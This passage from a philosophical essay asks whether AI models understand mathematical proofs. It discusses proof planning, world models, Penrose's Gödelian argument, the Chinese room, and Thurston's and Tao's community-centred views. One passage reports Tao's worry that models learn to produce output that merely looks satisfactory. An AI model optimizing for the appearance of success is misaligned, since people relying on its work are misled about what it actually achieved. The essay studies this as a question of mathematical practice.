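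To meet the tracking condition, a reader must see that the first line of algebra serves only the case of even n and is meant to bring out a factor of 2. To meet the rationality condition, the reader must also see why someone would split the problem this way, which is easy here because treating even and odd numbers separately is a standard way to prove something about all integers. Someone who only verifies the proof can read it from top to bottom without seeing any of this. The plan also has a different order from the written proof, because the proof's final inference belongs to the plan's first decision.

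One of the two conditions can hold without the other, as in James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The theorem concerns a group with n elements and identity 1. If a prime p divides n, then the number of solutions to xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p.

McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because the first p − 1 elements can be anything and the last must then be the inverse of their product. Moving the first element of a list to the end leaves the product equal to 1, so we can sort the lists into families whose members differ only by such moves. Since p is prime, a family has p members unless all the entries in the list are the same, in which case it has one. The one-member families correspond to the solutions of xᵖ = 1. If there are r of these and s of the larger families, then

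r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹

Since p divides both sp and nᵖ⁻¹, it divides r. For the symmetries of the triangle with p = 3, the solutions are the three rotations, and the equation is 3 + 11 × 3 = 6².

Each step is easy to check, but a reader may have no idea why anyone would think of these lists. McKay's introduction explains why by starting with p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, the identity appears exactly once in every row. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the identities off the main diagonal come in pairs. If the number of rows is even, the number of identities on the diagonal must therefore be even, and these correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. (The triangle's symmetry group has four solutions, the identity and the three reflections.) McKay's lists generalize the pairs in the table, and moving an element from the front to the back generalizes swapping a and b. A reader who sees this can reproduce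 the choice of lists, which had looked arbitrary.

Hamami and Morris consider it a strength of their account that it can locate a failure of understanding this precisely and suggest how to correct it. The account also lets them measure partial understanding as the share of the tree that a reader has reconstructed, perhaps with more weight on the harder decisions.

Understanding a proof in this sense is different from understanding why its theorem is true. In the algebraic proof about sums of two squares, the term 2abcd seems unmotivated until a reader tries to turn a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c² into two squares. Adding −2abcd to the first two terms gives (ac − bd)², adding 2abcd to the last two gives (ad + bc)², and the two added terms cancel. A reader who works this out has found a rational plan for the proof, but may not know about complex numbers and so may still think the cancellation is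 a lucky accident.

Avigad's earlier work lists eleven abilities that people associate with understanding a proof. Hamami and Morris divide them into three groups:

| Group | Abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Planning | Outline the proof; pick out its key points; explain why its steps are natural; say where it needs each hypothesis; relate it to the proof of a simpler theorem |
| Verification | Fill in details and justify steps on request; generalize the theorem, or weaken its hypotheses and conclusion together |
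| General proficiency | Restate the proof in other terms; give examples; calculate something that the theorem says exists; draw a relevant diagram |

They claim to explain the planning abilities and leave open whether general proficiency is part of understanding a proof. It seems wrong to put generalizing under verification. Lean's kernel verifies proofs but never proposes a generalization, whereas someone who knows a proof's plan can often see what else that plan would prove.

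A proof written by a model may not have come from a plan, but Hamami and Morris reply that a reader can proceed as if it had and construct one. Mathematicians already do this with proofs found partly by luck. To test whether a model itself understands a proof, a tester can check whether it can break a goal into sensible subgoals and say which of them a given step serves. A skeptic could object that a neural network has no intentions and so cannot reconstruct anyone's, but the tester can check for these abilities either way.

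### Tracking valid steps

Some AI researchers look for evidence of understanding in "world models". A world model is a set of representations inside an AI system that track the states of things and the rules by which those states change. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding.

In a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, a huge network of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could predict this and explain it by pointing out that none of its neighbors fell. They would still miss the real reason, which is that 641 is prime.

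In a proof, the states are the statements established so far and the rules are those of logic, so a world model that tracks them only verifies the proof. Gupta and Pruthi's best example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Zagier considers the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime. He gives a complicated rule that pairs off all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs off triples, but because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. In that triple y = z, so the prime equals x² + (2y)². For 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last gives 13 = 3² + 2².

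Many mathematicians can verify this proof easily but struggle to understand it. Checking its steps does not reveal why Zagier chose those triples, which step is crucial, or that the overall strategy is to count one set in two ways. Being able to identify these things is on Avigad's list of abilities, and Gupta and Pruthi point out that Hamami and Morris's criteria would give the same result.

One could reply that a world model can also represent more abstract things, such as the fact that 641 is prime or the purpose of a step. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, the world-model theory can fit any evidence, and that it explains understanding only by putting understanding into the states. This answer is too hasty, because Hamami and Morris's trees are precise enough that researchers could look for them inside a network and fail to find them, so a theory that includes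 them can be tested. Gupta and Pruthi are right that tracking valid steps is insufficient for understanding, but they have not shown that richer representations would also be insufficient. They claim only that a world model would not establish that an AI system understands, not that AI systems are unable to understand.

### The "artificial mathematician" objection

If understanding is only a set of abilities, a computer could in principle understand mathematics. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017) defend this conclusion in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection* against the view that computers never could. They define understanding a piece of mathematics as having the abilities considered appropriate and valuable for it in mathematical practice. They argue mostly through invented dialogues in which a mathematician raises objections and a philosopher answers them.

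The mathematician first objects that a computer only does what it is programmed to do. The philosopher replies that brains only follow the laws of chemistry, and that peer reviewers don't check whether an author exercised free will.

The mathematician then says that abilities are only symptoms, and that understanding is the mental representation behind them. The philosopher asks us to imagine a job candidate who is said to have the correct mental representation of a proof but has no mathematical abilities. Nobody would believe that, and the philosopher argues that we should be just as suspicious of the claim that someone with all the right abilities lacks understanding because the right representation is missing. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) add that we can't observe other people's mental states, and that we couldn't say which state is the right one without mentioning what it enables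 a person to do.

This argument shows that we identify the relevant states through abilities, but not that the states are those abilities. Doctors may identify an infection through its symptoms, but the infection is not the symptoms. The point about observation is also weaker for neural networks than for people. Nobody can examine what went on in Euclid's mind, but researchers can record every number that a network computes. They would still need to work out what those numbers do, so they cannot do without abilities as evidence.

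A third objection is that mathematical thinking is informal and computers are formal. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove answer with an analogy to weather. There may be no exact laws about clouds, but a program that simulated the air at a low enough level would still produce clouds. Likewise, a program could follow exact rules at a level below that of mathematical thoughts. This suggestion was fairly speculative in 2017, but large language models now work somewhat like this. They do exact arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody has given them explicit rules for having mathematical ideas.

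### Lookup tables and brute force

Correct output can come from systems that seem to understand nothing. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove mention Herbert Gelernter's early geometry program, which proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. The proof is ingenious, but the program could not appreciate the ingenuity, which played no part in how it found the proof. One good proof is weak evidence of a broad ability, so a system that gives good answers every time is a harder case for the view.

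Imagine a program that stores an answer to every question anyone might ask about groups. It looks up each question in a table and prints the answer. It seems able to do everything Paolo can, yet most people would deny that it understands groups.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove discuss the similar case of a student who has memorized a script. They point out that an ability covers what someone would do in a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. The student can answer the expected questions but will fail to rephrase the answer, recover from a mistake, criticize a bad argument or say what would follow from different assumptions. They conclude that the problem with memorization is this wide range of failures outside the script, which we can identify without examining what produces the performance.

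This deals with any table that could exist. If questions were only 100 characters long and used an alphabet of 30 symbols, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible questions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one string in 10⁵⁰ made sense, no one could build the table. Any real table has gaps, and questions its makers did not anticipate will expose them.

However, the imaginary table has no gaps. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove seem committed to saying that it understands groups, since they find it hard to see what could justify denying understanding to anything with the full range of abilities. Avigad has more room to disagree, because he says his account is closer to theories about mental representations than to theories about behavior, and the abilities it describes depend on one another. Someone who adds 37 and 48 in the usual way relies on knowing that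 7 + 8 = 15, and if they get that wrong, they will get the larger sum wrong too. In a table, changing the entry for 7 + 8 has no effect on the entry for 37 + 48. Avigad can therefore deny that the table has the same abilities, as long as he ignores only what a system is made of, not how its abilities depend on one another. But then correct answers alone are not enough to establish whether a system understands.

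A brute-force solver presents a different problem. It generates every possible sequence of formal statements, shortest first, and checks whether each is a proof of the target theorem. With unlimited time, it would find a proof of anything provable. But if there are just 10 options at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of 50 steps, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need more than 100 trillion times the age of the universe to check them all. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove make the same objection to exhaustive search, and add that it takes no account of what makes a theorem or a proof interesting.

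For Avigad, the amount of computation is essential to the case, because understanding is what spares a reasoner this search. How the effort grows with the length of the proof is more informative than the absolute amount, which is a poor measure because faster chips can bring a problem within a solver's reach without the solver understanding anything new. Doubling the length of the proof to 100 steps raises the number of sequences from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, but a mathematician who can break the longer proof into two manageable lemmas may need only about twice the effort.

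Requiring flexible abilities with feasible computing resources is a good way to rule out any lookup table or brute-force solver we are likely to meet. It doesn't draw a sharp line between understanding and its absence, or remove the intuition that a perfect lookup table lacks something. It is also hard to apply to current models, which may have seen a similar problem in training and may make many attempts in parallel. A correct proof doesn't show how much of it came from memory or search, so a tester would also want to change the problem and count the attempts.

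Another response is to require more than abilities. Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that practical understanding requires skills, which can be learned and partly controlled, and that someone who understands must be responsible for having those skills. In science, they must also deserve praise for developing them. The perfect table would presumably fail this test, since any credit belongs to whoever filled it in. The case of a trained model is less clear, because training changes it in somewhat the way practice changes a student, but engineers chose the training. However, praise may be the wrong criterion, since a student who learned group theory effortlessly from a brilliant teacher might deserve little credit for it and still understand it perfectly well.

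## The view that understanding needs conscious insight

Someone who thinks that even a perfect lookup table lacks something may conclude that no set of abilities is enough for understanding. On this view, people who understand a proof consciously see why it works, and a system without conscious experience understands nothing, however good its proofs are. Some defenders think that no computer could behave like a good mathematician, while others think that a computer might do so and still understand nothing.

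### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Penrose (1996) defends an argument from his book *Shadows of the Mind* that human mathematical understanding is not computation. The argument relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths. For any system F that includes basic arithmetic, let G(F) be an arithmetical sentence stating that F is consistent. Gödel proved that if F is consistent, F cannot prove G(F), even though G(F) is true.

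The simple version of the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following an algorithm that they can know to be sound.
2. Some formal system F then captures everything they can establish.
3. Since F is sound, it is consistent, so G(F) is true and F cannot prove it.
4. Mathematicians who know that F is sound can follow this reasoning, so they know that G(F) is true.
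5. They have therefore established something that F cannot, which contradicts step 2.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts that this rules out an algorithm we could know to be sound. But he does not think it rules out AI, because our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm without our being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose finds this implausible, since F would consist of axioms and rules that we rely on, and we ought to be able to see that they are correct. Chalmers answers that a brain or a neural network is not divided into axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an equivalent system that is, but one of its rules might be as complicated as the whole network, and nobody could tell by inspection that it was valid.

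Penrose also argues that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it and could use them to work out the formal system the robot represents. Engineers do know how they train today's models, but they can't tell from this whether everything a trained model asserts is true, which they would need to know to apply Gödel's theorem as Penrose does.

A newer argument in Penrose's book avoids the need to inspect F. Chalmers considers it much more challenging:

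1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to me. In short, "I am F".
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound, so F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F", is also sound.
3. Therefore G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove anything I can work out from that assumption.
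5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F is.

Step 2 assumes that I know my own reasoning to be sound. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, Chalmers argues that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. For any reasoner that can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of its own beliefs, Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it doesn't, so it would be inconsistent. A reasoner that is certain of its own consistency can follow this argument and conclude that it does not believe S. From this it can infer S, so it comes to believe S and is inconsistent.

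This derivation doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument gives us no particular reason to reject "I am F". Chalmers would instead give up the claim that we can be certain of our soundness, even if we are sound.

Penrose replies that the paradox arises only for a reasoner that may make assertions of any kind. He restricts his argument to "P-sentences", each of which states that a particular computation never halts. A reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else can consistently believe that all its assertions are true. It never has to assert S, because S is not a P-sentence. This shows that trusting oneself need not be paradoxical, but it is less clear that it saves Penrose's argument. The derivation of G(F′) depends on "I am F", which is not a P-sentence either. Penrose therefore has to let the reasoner rely on beliefs outside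 the restricted class, and Chalmers's construction may apply to those beliefs.

Other critics point out that mathematicians make mistakes, so Gödel's theorem may not apply to them. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they could establish in principle. Chalmers is willing to grant this. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Penrose. According to Koellner, he claimed as a "mathematically established fact" only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve.

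Penrose also did not believe that a computer could converse as fluently as the robot mathematician in his book, and he expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine that lacked understanding. Models now converse fluently, so he was wrong about that. It is still worth testing whether close questioning exposes them.

The AI proofs of 2026 do not refute Penrose's Gödelian argument. The argument is about P-sentences, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one, because a suitable program that searched for a counterexample would run forever if and only if the hypothesis is true. But the proof is in Lean, a fixed formal system, and Penrose never denied that a computer can derive theorems within such a system. He claims that people can see truths beyond any system they trust. A formal system can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and so can a model.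 Penrose thinks only people can be certain of their own consistency, and Chalmers doubts that even people can.

### A Chinese room for proofs

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that a computer could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding the language. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't know a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

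We can adapt the example to mathematics by replacing Searle with someone who can add and multiply but has never studied algebra. This person has a book containing all the numbers and rules that make up a model. Someone passes in the theorem about sums of two squares, and after an immense calculation, the person returns a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. When asked to adapt the proof to a² + 2b² or explain where i comes in, the person calculates again and returns an excellent answer. The room can do everything a tester could ask for, but the person inside doesn't know that the messages are about mathematics.

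According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the occupant is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and the whole system understands. Searle responds that if he memorized the rules and did all the calculations in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply from the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block, who think the result would be like two people sharing one head. If someone asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what they had for breakfast, the answers do not describe Searle. His failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't show that nobody in the room understands it. Likewise, in the mathematical version, the occupant's ignorance of algebra would not rule out the possibility that the calculation produces another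 mind that knows algebra.

Searle objects that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in this second mind is the behavior, and whether behavior is enough is what's in dispute. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that the room understands. But Searle claims to know that it doesn't, and the occupant's ignorance can't establish this, because a system can understand something that its parts don't, as a mathematician understands algebra though no single neuron in her brain does.

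Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable because its real scale is hard to picture. If a model needed a trillion calculations to produce each word, a person doing one calculation per second would take about 32,000 years per word.

It is harder to say what the room lacks when the task is mathematics than when it is ordinary conversation. Searle's occupant doesn't know that a certain symbol stands for hamburgers. Supporters of the robot reply would give the computer cameras and arms so that it could learn about hamburgers much as a child does. But mathematicians can't see or touch Gaussian integers, so sensory contact can't be the only thing they have that the room lacks. If understanding Gaussian integers means being able to work with them, the room understands them. Anyone who denies this has to say what else a mathematician has, and conscious experience is the obvious candidate.

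### What insight feels like

In *Intuition in Mathematics*, Chudnoff develops Gödel's suggestion that mathematical intuition resembles perception. When you see mail in your mailbox, you become convinced that it is there, and you also seem to be aware of the mail that makes your conviction true. A clairvoyant could have the same conviction without seeming to be aware of the mail. Chudnoff thinks that someone who intuits that a circle is symmetrical about its diameters likewise seems to be aware of what makes this true. By this analogy, a mathematician who believes a theorem only because Lean's kernel accepted a proof is like the clairvoyant, convinced of the theorem without seeming to be aware of what makes it true.

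Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, describes a reader who trusts that a proof is valid and has gone through every step, but can't see how the conclusion follows. After many readings, the reader finally sees it. The reader already believed that the conclusion followed, so the change must lie somewhere else. It might be a change in how the reader can use the proof in reasoning, or it might be a new conscious experience. Bourget argues for the experience. (Mathematicians don't stop understanding a proof when they fall asleep, but he can say that they remain disposed to have the experience when they need it.)

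A defender of the ability view would say that the reader can also do something new, such as say what each step is for, and that the feeling is only a sign of this ability. A reader with the feeling but none of the abilities would be no more convincing than Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's job candidate.

Bourget's account also implies that people grasp less mathematics than they think. We can easily see that 7 × 100 = 700, but it is much harder to see that 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which is the same fact in binary. He infers that, with large numbers, we mostly grasp only symbols and rules that let us imitate thinkers who grasp the numbers themselves. If he is right, a person multiplying large numbers is in much the same position as the occupant of Searle's room. Bourget can allow that we grasp large numbers weakly, but it would be odd to deny that an expert in arithmetic understands it.

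A more serious problem is that a feeling of insight can accompany an error. Chudnoff notes that hallucinating mail in the mailbox feels just like seeing it, and Bourget accepts that people can grasp false propositions. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem that mathematicians accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Many readers must have felt that they saw why the theorem was true. The logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on principles he took to be laws of logic, but Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. In both cases further mathematics exposed the error, and introspection would not have been enough.

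One can reply that real sight makes us aware of things even though hallucinations occur. Similarly, genuine insight would be the feeling together with the right connection to the mathematical facts. But then the feeling is at most one part of understanding, and people have to check for the connection in the usual ways.

It is also unclear how closely these feelings are tied to understanding. In *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, Inglis (2026) asks whether someone must fully understand a proof to appreciate its beauty. The philosopher Manning doubts whether intuition has any distinctive feel.

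### Why a behavioral test cannot settle the question

Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate a person's behavior from what it takes to produce conscious experience. The AI proofs of 2026 are evidence about behavior. Neither they nor a harder test can refute Searle, because his argument already assumes perfect performance. Asking a model whether it had a flash of insight would not help either. Models learn from many human descriptions of such moments, so a model could produce a convincing one whether or not it had the experience.

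Behavior doesn't prove that other people are conscious either, and some of Searle's critics argue that if we accept it as evidence for people, we should accept it for the room. But each of us knows from our own case what understanding a proof is like, and other people have brains like ours, so it is reasonable to rely more on behavior when judging a person than when judging a model.

People who hold that understanding needs conscious insight, but think a computer could match a mathematician's behavior without consciousness, must accept that two systems could prove the same theorems, give the same explanations and teach equally well, yet only one of them would understand mathematics. Penrose doesn't have to accept this, because he thinks conscious understanding affects what mathematicians can do. For the same reason, evidence about behavior can count against his view.

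### The rule-following argument

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue, without appealing to consciousness, that no record of correct answers is enough to make a model's proofs trustworthy in the right way. They take the argument from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined a function called "quus", which agrees with addition until the numbers get larger than any that people have ever added, and then gives different answers, so every sum anyone has checked fits both functions.

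A model also learns from finitely many examples, so its use of a concept could match ours in every case so far and then differ in the next. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. They conclude that even a perfect record gives us only probable grounds for trusting the model's next proof. They compare this to the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it overwhelmingly likely that a number is prime but does not prove it. They argue that mathematical justification requires more than high probability.

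One objection is that people also learn addition from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown such deviations to be rare and easy to correct. Language models, by contrast, are more like an alien intelligence and have already behaved strangely. For instance, some early models could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed to prove the same for √3.

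This answer keeps the argument from undermining all human mathematics, but it also weakens the case against models. Shared biology and past experience only make it probable that a colleague means addition by "plus". If probable grounds are enough for trusting a colleague, Tanswell and Berg can't reject a model's proofs just because the grounds for trusting it are probable. They also ask us to suppose that models have become as reliable as we like. Long experience with such a model should then count in its favor, as it does for people, and the failures of early models would be poor evidence against it.

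The argument also applies less directly to formal proofs. If a model wrote 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 of a Lean proof about ordinary whole numbers, the kernel would reject it, whatever the model had learned to do with the symbol "+". Tanswell and Berg worry that a model translating an informal proof into a formal language could change the theorem or add an assumption. That is a real danger, but people already have to guard against it with any formal proof.

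People and models still differ in how they come to agree with mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg hold that mathematical knowledge depends on mathematicians' widespread agreement in judgment, which rests on a shared way of life that language models do not have. If they are right, what a model lacks may have more to do with membership in a community than with private experience.

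## The view that understanding belongs to the community of mathematicians

One can study mathematical understanding by asking what mathematicians achieve together, rather than what goes on in a single mind. The best-known statement of this approach is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the Fields Medalist William Thurston. He argued that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. By this standard, a correct proof that nobody can share is unfinished at best.

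Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems, because the latter question assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He notes that people new to computers may print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for it because they wanted understanding rather than a list of answers. Similarly, he thinks the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-color theorem arose largely because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

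Thurston also points out that people understand the same piece of mathematics in many ways. They can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent line, the speed at an instant, the best linear approximation to a function, or a rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹. He remembers working to absorb each idea and reconcile it with the others. The differences between these ideas start to disappear when mathematicians translate them into formal definitions, so a written proof records only part of what its author knows. Mathematicians pass on much of the rest in person. Thurston says an expert can often explain a new proof to another expert in the same subfield in minutes, while the same proof fills an hour's talk or a paper of 15 to 20 pages that takes hours or days to read.

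### Thurston's two fields

His main evidence comes from two periods of his own career. He began with foliations, which divide a space into layers, and quickly proved several major theorems. His papers assumed background that few readers had. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought that good questions remained, but that by 1994 few people understood the subject as well as its experts once had.

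When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he took the opposite approach. He had proved a large part of his geometrization conjecture, which says roughly that every such space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries. But he put most of his effort into explaining the background, and mailed his course notes to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, while other parts were the reverse. He was also slow to publish some of his theorems, which left others room to prove them. The field flourished, and other mathematicians found new proofs of his result.

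The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on Thurston's memory of two fields. It also doesn't isolate the effect of understanding, since he thinks people left foliations partly because they needed credit for proving theorems and expected him to prove them first.

Thurston was also defending himself in his essay. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that it was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his geometrization work in a critique of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he was describing the kind of understanding a teacher wants for students, and that he had steered the discussion away from the need for proofs in the written record. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor add in *As Thurston Says* that mathematicians as distinguished as Thurston give conflicting accounts of what proof is for.

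### From open problems to textbooks

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), another Fields medallist, works out what Thurston's standard would mean once proofs are plentiful. The essay is based on a lecture he gave in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that models would soon be able to do a fair share of research mathematics, and by the end of the year they could.

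Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. In the past, progress toward one usually brought progress toward the others. Someone who solved a hard problem tended to invent a technique that others then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for progress toward the other goals. Tao expects this to change because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks AI is especially likely to weaken the proxy, because models learn to produce output that looks satisfactory and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise.

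He then tries to state what mathematicians want from problem solving, and revises his statement whenever he finds a way to satisfy it without giving them what they want.

| Version | Goal | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Solve as many unsolved problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| 2 | Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands them |
| 3 | Also communicate them clearly | Other mathematicians don't take them up |
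| 4 | Also have the community digest and accept them | They never become part of the standard theory |
| 5 | Also incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao leaves open whether this version is final |

The result is a pipeline with five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up, getting it digested and accepted, and "canonicalization". In the last stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to neighboring results and teach it to students. For example, the theorem about sums of two squares began as an observation about numbers like 65, and textbooks now present it as a case of the fact that norms multiply.

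AI speeds up the early stages much more than the late ones, so Tao expects work to pile up between them. There are already signs of this on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. It has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. Some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so themselves. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting one. He also proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call even a formally checked proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it.

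Better writing by models would help, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can see where to slow down. A model may write the routine and the difficult steps equally smoothly, which makes the proof easy to read but hard to learn from. In McKay's proof of Cauchy's theorem, for instance, thinking of the lists is hard and the counting that follows is easy, but readers couldn't see this in a text that gave both the same emphasis.

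Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which frustrated him when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he came to seek them out. But Tao is an exceptional reader, and Thurston's difficult papers on foliations drove people away. A difficult text probably helps only when it is difficult because the mathematics is, and when the reader has enough background to get through it.

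### Problem solving as a proxy

In September 2026, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. They write that the solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that years of talks, discussion and simplification would follow, ideally ending in a textbook presentation for students. AI companies, however, often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or connected them to earlier work.

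Thousands of mathematicians signed, but the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports the medallists. At about age 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which led him to write out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and take differences. The first differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the next are 12, 18 and 24, and after that they are all 6. He worked out from examples that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers eventually gives the constant n!. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he met them later in his education.

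Gowers refused to sign because he doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some mathematicians work on problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding because it helps them solve problems, and he thinks both temperaments are legitimate. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also warn against simple generalizations about what mathematicians value. This weakens the medallists' claim as a description of the profession. The medallists could still argue that mathematics as a whole needs understanding even if some mathematicians mainly want answers, because problem solvers have also relied on ideas that others made clear enough to use.

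### Proofs that people can share

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and build understanding into their ideal of proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable because proofs let people believe a theorem without relying on testimony. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. To do so, they must be able to grasp its ideas and discuss them. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider the common view that formal proofs are the ideal.

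Someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish its 17 million lines in under five and a half years. A determined person could therefore, in principle, check the proof without trusting anyone, but would probably still have no idea why the hypothesis is true. This makes it better to object that such a proof is unintelligible than that it must be accepted on testimony. The theorem is proved either way, but whether the proof does everything mathematicians want from one remains in dispute.

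### Whether the view excludes models by definition

Thurston suggests that we might define mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". No model could be a mathematician by that definition. If we similarly defined understanding as something only a human community can have, we would conclude that models lack it without testing any of them, but only because of how we had defined the word.

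Thurston doesn't define understanding this way, however. He calls it "an individual and internal matter", and claims only that the purpose of mathematicians is to spread it among people. This is a claim about the value of understanding, not its nature, and his own career shows why the two should be kept separate. When he first proved his theorem about three-dimensional spaces, he had a complete and carefully checked argument that almost nobody else had the background to follow. If he had never managed to explain it, his work would have been of little use to anyone else, but it would be strange to say that he hadn't understood it.

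Defenders of the community view can reply that people find out whether they understand an argument by explaining it to others. Kempe presumably felt that he understood why four colors are enough, though his proof was flawed. Successful communication is therefore good evidence of understanding, but failed communication is weaker evidence that understanding is missing, because the audience may be unable to follow. Thurston's private ways of thinking were foreign to most topologists, and a model's could be even more foreign.

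Thurston's standard doesn't require good explanations to come from humans. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. If models learn to explain their proofs well, their work could meet the standard, whether or not they understand it themselves.

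Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that good explanations would be enough. He argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, so people would understand less if models did the writing, however clear the result. He has much the same worry about models that digest proofs for us. He compares a person who passes on a model's explanation to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws but learns very little about chess. This is a good reason to distrust secondhand explanations, but people can still learn from reading, since students have always learned most of their mathematics from proofs that other people wrote.

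### The classification of finite simple groups

The community view also has to account for human proofs that no individual fully understands, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The three rotations of an equilateral triangle, for example, form a simple group. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of three well-described types (cyclic of prime order, alternating, or "of Lie type") or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

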